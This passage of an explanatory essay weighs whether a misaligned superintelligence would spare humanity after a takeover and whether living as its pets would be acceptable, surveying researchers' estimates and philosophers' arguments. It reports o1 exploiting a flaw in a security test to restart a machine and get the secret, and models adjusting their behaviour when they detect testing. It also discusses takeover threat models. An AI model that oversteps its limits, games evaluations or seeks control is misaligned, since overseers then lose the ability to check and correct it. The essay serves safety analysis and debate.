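Yudkowsky also has to explain why the AI would want every last bit of sunlight. His evidence is a computer-security test of OpenAI's model o1. The machine o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the testing setup, started a new copy of the machine and had it print the secret. He argues that training a model to solve hard problems tends to produce this sort of persistence, and that companies won't stop at an easygoing AI when a more persistent one makes more money.

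### Two meanings of caring slightly

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, returned to the question in autumn 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He agrees with Christiano that sparing humans would probably take well under a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. But whether an AI that cares slightly about humans would give up a billionth depends on how it weighs their survival against its other goals.

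A commenter on the notes imagines an AI that loses one point for every living human it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use as it likes. Eight billion people are then worth eight million stars, so the AI would give up the solar system to save us. But a galaxy like ours has at least 100 billion stars, and billions of galaxies are within reach. If sparing us delayed the AI enough to lose a billionth of the total, it would lose at least one whole galaxy, which it values more than 12,000 times as much as all of us. It would therefore kill us all to avoid the delay, even though it cares about every one of us.

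An AI might reserve a fixed share of its resources, say a millionth, for things it cares about slightly. If keeping humans alive took a billionth, that share would be a thousand times what was needed. This is what Greenblatt means by slight care, and he thinks it comes naturally to people, few of whom would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not keep us. People on the two sides are often picturing different AIs when they say that an AI might care "a tiny bit", and the small amount humans need to survive is reassuring only if the AI is the kind Greenblatt describes.

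### What the care would be for

Even an AI with resources to spare for us might not use them to keep us as we are. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, but he expects some other arrangement of matter to satisfy that preference better than we would. People who love nature might redesign it to end wild animals' suffering, and an AI that loved humanity might similarly replace us with an improved imitation. The commenter with the 1,000-point stars expects crude simulated humans who say "amazing work!!!" around the clock.

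Christiano thinks this misdescribes ordinary kindness. Many people care a little about what actual cows want, which is different from wanting the world to contain cow-shaped objects. If you try to help some creatures and they tell you they would regard your help as murder, you try something else. An AI that cared about us this way would need only enough respect for our objections not to kill us, rather than a perfect theory of human welfare.

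Soares doubts that it is that simple. An AI could satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, which perhaps only the most careful people would survive. It might also lead us, through a series of changes we accept one at a time, to a condition we would have rejected at the start. Still, the exchange moved him slightly towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them in some direction it prefers. That would be a kind of domestication, though it would not have to take generations.

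Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that an AI might spare humans without being fond of them. Its values might include respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist, picked up in a messy way from human culture. Such an AI would see no reason to create humans if there were none, but it would respect the boundaries of any it found, and would do the same for octopus people. This answers the problem of the better substitute, because replacing someone violates their boundaries. Humans would then be in a position closer to a wild chimpanzee's than a pet's, except that the AI would have some scruples about taking their habitat.

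Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that scruples like these would last. A superintelligence will examine its own ideas, and it may conclude that there is nothing special about whoever happened to be alive when it took over. Habryka suspects he would reach a similar conclusion himself if he thought for long enough. Christiano doesn't believe humanity as a whole would reason its way out of nearly all its kindness to existing creatures, though neither of them can point to a mind that has reflected this much.

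The disagreement is about what values an AI would get from training. Christiano and Greenblatt expect that training could easily produce some care for the people who actually exist, the kind that reserves a share for them. Soares and Yudkowsky expect it to produce either no care or a distorted preference that something other than caring for those people would satisfy better.

### What today's models can tell us

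Chatbots are usually considerate towards people, and in 2023 somebody raised this with Soares as evidence that AI might care about them. He agreed that language models show some understanding of human values, but replied that a model can predict how a caring person sounds without caring about anyone. Even if a model did care, he expected it to care about things that accompany human welfare now but would no longer do so once the AI was powerful enough.

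Christiano gives the same behavior more weight. Developers train models to imitate people, who are somewhat kind, and to treat their users well. He sees no reason this should be a worse source of kindness than human evolution was. In the discussion of his notes in 2025, Greenblatt said a slight preference for respecting existing beings was reasonably likely to appear even if companies did only the alignment work they need to sell their products. A participant in that discussion agreed that language models have some kindness, but gave roughly even odds that an AI able to reason about its own goals would end up pursuing only the strongest of them.

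The evidence has since become harder to interpret. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a lecture in Toronto that November in which Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and already adjust their behavior in response. Kind behavior in a test may therefore mean that a model is kind, or only that it has learned what testers like to see. This matters especially here because we want to know how an AI would treat people once they could no longer check on it or switch it off.

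### The estimates

Greenblatt has given the most detailed estimates of human survival, and he has become more optimistic. In the 2023 thread, he gave a 50 percent chance that a misaligned AI that took over would kill more than 99 percent of people. If it did, he put the chance that it would kill everyone at two-thirds, which makes the chance of extinction after a takeover about one in three. He later revised his estimates to perhaps a 40 percent chance that more than half of humanity would die and a 20 percent chance that more than 99 percent would.

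In notes from 2025, Greenblatt estimates an 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cares or because somebody would pay it. He puts the chance that a slight motive would not be enough at about 20 percent. The AI might be in too much of a hurry, several AIs might be racing each other, or the AI might never get around to it, as human organizations seldom act on their most trivial priorities. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70 percent that a slight motive exists and is enough.

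After some adjustments, including one for AIs that care much more than slightly, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15 percent. He adds about 4 percentage points for AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them, and about 5 for killing during the takeover, which brings the chance of extinction to roughly 25 percent. On average across possible futures, including those in which some people survive, he expects about half of all people now alive to die.

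The result depends almost entirely on Greenblatt's 85 percent chance that the AI would care at least a little, for any reason. The commenter with the 1,000-point stars puts that chance no higher than 10 to 15 percent. Using that figure instead lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough from about 70 percent to about 10 percent. Another LessWrong response puts expected deaths after a takeover at around 89 percent, partly because its writer doubts that a misaligned AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies human survival is worth. Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort, and the spread of estimates supports his view that the topic is very speculative.

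These estimates can also count fairly grim outcomes as survival. Greenblatt counts people as surviving if the AI boils the oceans and keeps everyone in shelters, but as dead if it rewires their brains to approve of it.

All of these figures assume that a takeover has happened. Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned in his Toronto lectures of a high risk of a takeover within three years. He called it "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, and thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition or soon afterwards (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). According to the article's subtitle, he says AI will probably kill most of us, which is stronger than the words quoted from him. In an interview published the following week, Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10 percent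 than to 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

If Christiano's 2023 estimate still stands, a 50 percent chance of takeover and a 50 percent chance that a takeover would kill billions of people give about a one in four chance of that many deaths. Christiano did not make this calculation in the lecture, and he may have changed his mind about how likely a takeover is to kill billions. In 2023 he said the exact figure made little difference to how much he worried about AI, because the chance of billions of deaths was unacceptable whether it was 10 percent or 90 percent.

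In 2026, a LessWrong commenter who posts as "random developer" estimated that if anyone builds superintelligence, there is about a one-in-six chance of avoiding doom, and that nearly all of that chance is "humans as house pets". The commenter believes nobody can align a superintelligence, however long they work on it, and so concludes that we can hope for nothing better, without the conditions Musk attached to that idea. In the commenter's view, an AI might like people enough to keep them, but the AI would make that choice, and people would have about as much say in it as dogs have now.

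## Whether life as a well-treated pet would be acceptable

A dog with a decent owner gets food, veterinary care and a warm place to sleep without having to work. Hundreds of millions of people can't count on food and medical care, and many of them would accept the life Wozniak described when he said that people want to be the family pet.

In a LessWrong comment on Yudkowsky's essay about the sun, a reader asks why human values should rule out living as pets. The commenter supposes that we can build AIs that care about us enough to keep us as pets, but don't know how to build ones that care more. Yudkowsky has suggested that our values are a jumble of drives that once helped our ancestors have children. On that view, evolution would have given us a horror of being pets only if submitting to the powerful had left people with fewer descendants. The commenter thinks submission usually left them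 with more, since people who rebelled against rulers like Genghis Khan were less likely to have children. Another theory traces people's values to their early experiences, and almost everyone begins life in the care of parents much more powerful than they are.

The commenter's evolutionary argument is weak. Conquerors with armies are recent in evolutionary terms, and people in many foraging bands mock, shun or occasionally kill anyone who tries to boss the others around, so resentment of masters could be as old as obedience. The commenter's other point, that it is better to be a happy pet than dead, is much harder to deny. But it doesn't show that a pet's life would be good, since most people serving life sentences would also rather live than die.

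### Why a kind owner is still a master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that we should not want to be the pets of even a kind superintelligence, because pets are not free. He relies on *republicanism*, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. On the most familiar view of freedom, you are free if nobody stops you from doing what you want. Republicans also require that nobody be able to stop you whenever they like. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Philip Pettit, the leading republican philosopher today, who says that freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with almost no difficulty or penalty.

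In republican political theory, *domination* means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the person affected has no control over it, even if it is neither random nor spiteful. If you ask a friend to lock up your whisky and can get the key back by asking, your friend interferes with your choices but doesn't dominate you.

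Pettit's example of an unfree animal is a horse whose rider leaves the reins slack. The horse goes where it likes only while the rider allows it. Similarly, a kind dog owner can shut the door at any time without anyone's permission. Kindness makes the owner less likely to use this power, but doesn't take it away.

One objection is that a friendly AI would interfere only when it was in our interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. In his view, a government's power is compatible with freedom because citizens can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. A friendly AI might consult us about everything and listen carefully to our answers, but we could do nothing if it stopped.

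Rost argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Few voters can follow a central bank's models, but a legislature can hire economists who do, and it can change the bank's mandate. Nobody could check a superintelligence's reasoning that way, except perhaps another superintelligence. Government by a superintelligence fails four of Rost's six tests. Institutional reforms might fix two of those failures by limiting what the AI may decide and keeping human institutions able to cope without it. Rost thinks the other two tests, which require giving citizens reasons they can understand and avoiding domination, need new political theory.

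The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI whose makers could guarantee that it would never want to harm us. He admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but points out that if such an AI did want to eat us, it could. We would be free only if the AI were unable to act against us, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with its desires fixed in this way would count as an agent. He also warns that fixing an AI's idea of our interests would make any mistakes in it permanent.

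The doubt about agency seems wrong. Replying to Sparrow in *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) observes that you are presumably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet you are still an agent. It also seems odd to count what the AI could do if it wanted to. Your neighbour could strangle you in your sleep if he wanted to, but you don't normally think of him as your master. Republicans can answer that the neighbour would go to prison for it, while nobody could punish the AI. That difference is real, but it matters less as the chance that the AI will ever want to hurt us approaches zero.

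Sparrow's last test, the "eyeball test," also comes from Pettit. In a free society, people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference, and Pettit proposes this as a way to tell whether anyone is dominating anyone else. Sparrow expects us to fail the test. Knowing that we lived at the AI's mercy, we would have good reason to flatter it, as dogs work to please whoever feeds them, and we would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react. However, the test assumes that people can generally tell when somebody dominates them. People who grew up under a reliably kind AI might not feel any fear, so they could pass the test while the AI still had complete power over them.

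Sparrow concludes that making AI friendly would not solve the problem, and that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. Luck uses an analogy with flying to explain why this matters. People fly despite the risk of a crash because the best case is that they arrive. If the best case were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, you could refuse to board whatever the odds of a crash.

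As Luck notes, that assumes the alternatives aren't worse. The LessWrong commenter compares being a pet with being dead, while Sparrow compares it with a world in which nobody builds the AI. Both could be right, because being a pet could be worth choosing once a superintelligence exists and still be a poor reason to build one.

### Whether the argument condemns too much

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the AI. An all-powerful, perfectly good God could interfere in our lives whenever he chose, and we could neither overthrow him nor meet him as equals. If domination is reason enough not to want a friendly AI to exist, it is also reason enough not to want God to exist. Some atheists would accept that conclusion, but anyone who doesn't has to reject one of Sparrow's premises.

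Luck would change the premise that we should want to be completely free. Luck thinks we should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as we can have while something wise and good can still stop us when it would be right to. If humanity, corrupted by luxury, decided to attack every alien civilization that might ever threaten it, an AI that couldn't act against our interests would let us destroy or enslave everyone else, while an AI that could would stop us. The second future is better, even though the AI in it dominates us.

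This shows that it can be good for somebody to have the power to stop us, as republicans already believe about the police, but not that this somebody should be permanent and answerable to no one. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) reply in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* that Luck's approach is highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master, and claims only that the loss of freedom would not by itself make such an AI bad.

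Parenthood is a more ordinary test of Sparrow's argument. Parents decide where a child lives, what it eats and whom it sees, and the child can't leave, so the argument might imply that nobody should have parents. In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, Gheaus (2020) gives a republican answer. Parents do dominate their children, but some of that domination is justified, because close and affectionate care requires discretion, and constant monitoring would ruin it. Even justified domination is regrettable, though, and should be kept to a minimum. Gheaus would do this by stopping parents from shutting out other adults who care about the child, so that a child who gets poor care at home has somewhere else to go, and by letting children make more of their own choices as they grow.

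The comparison with parents weakens Sparrow's argument without refuting it. Domination can be worth accepting for the sake of something else, so showing that a friendly AI would dominate us isn't enough to reject it. But most of what makes parental power tolerable would be missing. Young children can't yet run their own lives, while adult humans already do. Parental power also ends when children grow up, and a court can remove a child from a cruel home. After an AI takeover, no court would have authority over the AI.

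Several superintelligences might restrain one another, much as Gheaus wants several adults to look after each child. Readers of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog have argued about this using Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent machines called Minds run a rich and permissive society. One reader likes the novels but thinks the humans in them are pets, because only other Minds can hold a Mind to account. The same reader says that pets can be treated well but can also be "abused or spayed". Another reader objects that this argument just rejects the premise that the Minds are benevolent.

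Benevolence would rule out abuse but not spaying. People who love their cats have them neutered, keep them in at night, and ask the vet to put them down when they are old and in pain. They do these things partly for the cat's sake, and they don't need its agreement. Anyone who finds the idea of being a well-treated pet attractive is probably thinking of the food and the warm bed and overlooking decisions like these.

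### From wolf to dog

Over many generations, keepers also change the animals they keep. Tyson and Musk discussed machines breeding docile humans, and a LessWrong post, *Are we the Wolves now?*, explores the idea in more detail. People turned wolves into dogs by choosing which ones had puppies. An AI that controlled human reproduction might select for obedience, a calm temperament, skill at particular tasks, or bodies that use fewer resources. With gene editing and artificial wombs, it wouldn't need to wait for ordinary breeding.

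Even ordinary breeding can be quick. In an experiment begun in Siberia in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut let only the tamest farm foxes in each generation reproduce. By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for people's attention and licked them. Six human generations take about 150 years. A commenter on the post points out that an AI could also shape people's behavior with rewards and punishments, which would work within a single lifetime.

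The post asks whether any of this would be bad, since people bred for calm and good health might suffer much less than we do. But they might also be unable to question their situation. Their happiness would be poor evidence that the change was a good idea, because a keeper that selects for contentment will get contented animals whatever else it does to them. We therefore can't decide whether to accept such a future just by imagining how satisfied its inhabitants would be.

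A keeper who is fond of an animal may still breed it in ways that harm it. Many pugs and French bulldogs struggle to breathe because people find flat faces endearing and breed for them. If an AI were fond of some human trait, such as gratitude or big eyes, it might breed our descendants to have more of it than is good for them.

Humans might be domesticated without an AI takeover. Matt Jones, a computer scientist at Swansea University, argued in a lecture at Gresham College in London on 3 February 2026 that domestication comes through comfort and convenience. *Will You Be AI's Pet?* (Jones, 2026) begins with his two well-fed dogs, then turns to their ancestors, the wolves that lingered near human campfires for warmth and scraps. Jones asks where AI's campfires are now and who has chosen to sit beside them.

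He uses five animals to describe possible futures:

- In a dog's life, AI provides everything: it orders the groceries, catches illnesses before the symptoms appear and arranges your company. You gradually stop being able to do these things yourself.
- In a cat's life, AI helps but doesn't supervise, and you can ignore it or leave.
- A reptile has choices, but only inside surroundings that somebody else has carefully designed.
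- A bird is safe and clever, and its cage is too rigid for what it can do.
- A fish lives in a wholly artificial world and stays healthy only while whoever runs the tank remains kind and competent.

Jones imagines a cat with a better life than Musk's. Musk chose a house cat to show how far below the machines we would be, while Jones's cat goes out through the cat flap and spends the night hunting. By Pettit's standard, however, if the AI can lock the flap, the cat's life is only a more pleasant form of the dog's.

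Jones's examples come from existing products, including systems that interpret babies' cries, track employees' moods and monitor old people at home. Families understandably want to know if an elderly parent has fallen. But his team at Swansea gave this kind of data back to the older people themselves, as heatmaps, physical objects and AI-generated stories, to help them make sense of their own lives. The sensors can be much the same in both cases, but the two uses differ in who gets the information and decides what to do about it.

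Jones thinks fear of a superintelligent takeover distracts from more immediate dangers, but the two are connected. Minsky thought people couldn't unplug a powerful computer because they would have come to depend on it, and a society that had lived like pet dogs for decades would be less able to refuse anything. For now, people can mostly still choose to stop using the technology. Jones calls for "re-wilding", by which he means technology that intervenes less and leaves people to make their own choices, including inefficient ones.

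### Musk's neural lace

Musk's own solution is to make humans less like pets by making them more like the AI. Right after his house-cat remark at the 2016 Code Conference, he proposed adding a digital layer to the brain. ScienceAlert reports that he compared it to the layers we already have, the cortex, which does most of our reasoning, and the limbic system, which is more involved in emotion and drives. Those two work together, and a third layer could work with both. Musk called the device a *neural lace*, a term he took from Banks, and suggested that surgeons might inject it into the jugular vein and let it travel to the brain in the blood.

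Musk's reasoning is that if the superintelligence is part of you, you have no separate owner. Teslarati's *Elon Musk reveals details on Neuralink brain-computer with human housecat prevention plan*, written after he founded the implant company Neuralink, describes his hope that billions of people with AI extensions would decide the future together. This would also answer Sparrow, at least if everyone who wanted an extension could have one and nobody else controlled it.

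One objection is that the biological part stays slow. Suppose your brain does a fraction *b* of the work on some task, and the digital layer does the rest *k* times faster than you could. The combination is 1/(*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*) times faster than you alone, which can never be more than 1/*b*. If your brain still does a tenth of the work, you can become at most ten times faster, however good the chip is. A separate AI has no brain slowing it down. You could keep up by letting *b* shrink towards zero, but then the digital layer would be making nearly all the decisions.

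Musk could reply that the limbic system is already slower and simpler than the cortex, yet much of the cortex's activity goes toward satisfying limbic drives. But that works because the cortex evolved as part of the same animal. A digital layer would serve the rest of you only if somebody had given it the right goals, so the lace would still require a solution to the alignment problem. Banks's novels aren't reassuring, since plenty of his characters have neural laces and the Minds still run everything.

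Neuralink has achieved something much more modest. In 2017 its staff thought a revolutionary device would need to read about a million neurons at once, and Musk hoped to have a product for severe brain injuries in about four years. The company implanted its first patient in January 2024, with a device that has 1,024 electrodes. By early 2026 about twenty people with paralysis had joined its trials. They use the implant to control computers by thinking, which can greatly improve their lives but doesn't make them any better able to overrule a superintelligence.

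### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, would rather change how the AI feels about us. He told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025 that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants" (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *'They're going to be much smarter than us'*). He thinks companies are wrong to try to keep AI submissive, because it will be much smarter than they are and will find ways around them. Egan, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, quotes him as saying that a baby controlling its mother is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

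Babies control their mothers only in a loose sense. A baby's crying gets it fed because its mother cares about it, and it wouldn't work on someone who didn't. Hinton's model therefore describes an AI that is already aligned, and he said he didn't know how to build one technically. He was still making the proposal in 2026, when it set off an argument among cognitive scientists about whether AI is a new kind of being or just a prediction tool, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

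He did offer a reason the care might last, which is that most superintelligent mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is reasonable up to a point, since if you love your children, you won't take a pill that makes you stop. But if there are many AIs, "most" may not be enough, and an instinct that was slightly wrong from the start would be just as likely to last.

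An AI mother would dominate us as surely as a pet owner would. Hinton's comparison is more appealing because good mothers want their children to grow up and become independent, which owners don't want for their pets. An AI with that attitude would try to make itself less necessary. It might even help us become its equals, which would probably take something like Musk's lace. If it wanted us to stay dependent for ever, we would still be pets.

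Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, told the same conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency, and she said no one should be asked to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. Hinton, however, worries that AI won't remain a tool. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred to build cooperative relationships between humans and AI. But cooperation gives people a say only while the AI needs them or cares what they think.

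### Not building it

If Sparrow is right, we should stop developing superintelligence before anyone needs a neural lace to keep up with it or a motherly AI to protect them. Hinton has moved somewhat toward this position. Constantin (2026) reports in *'We're creating alien beings'* that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

Refraining from building a superintelligence only works if everyone does it. If one company or country builds one while the rest hold back, the people who held back will become pets too, with no say in what kind of owner they get. Sparrow's argument gives people a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't include a way to enforce one.

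The LessWrong commenter thinks a dislike of being a pet shouldn't affect the decision much. On this view, a treaty against superintelligence would be right if it gave researchers time to make AIs that care about us more, and wrong if it made extinction more likely. Sparrow would also count the loss of freedom. He allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.
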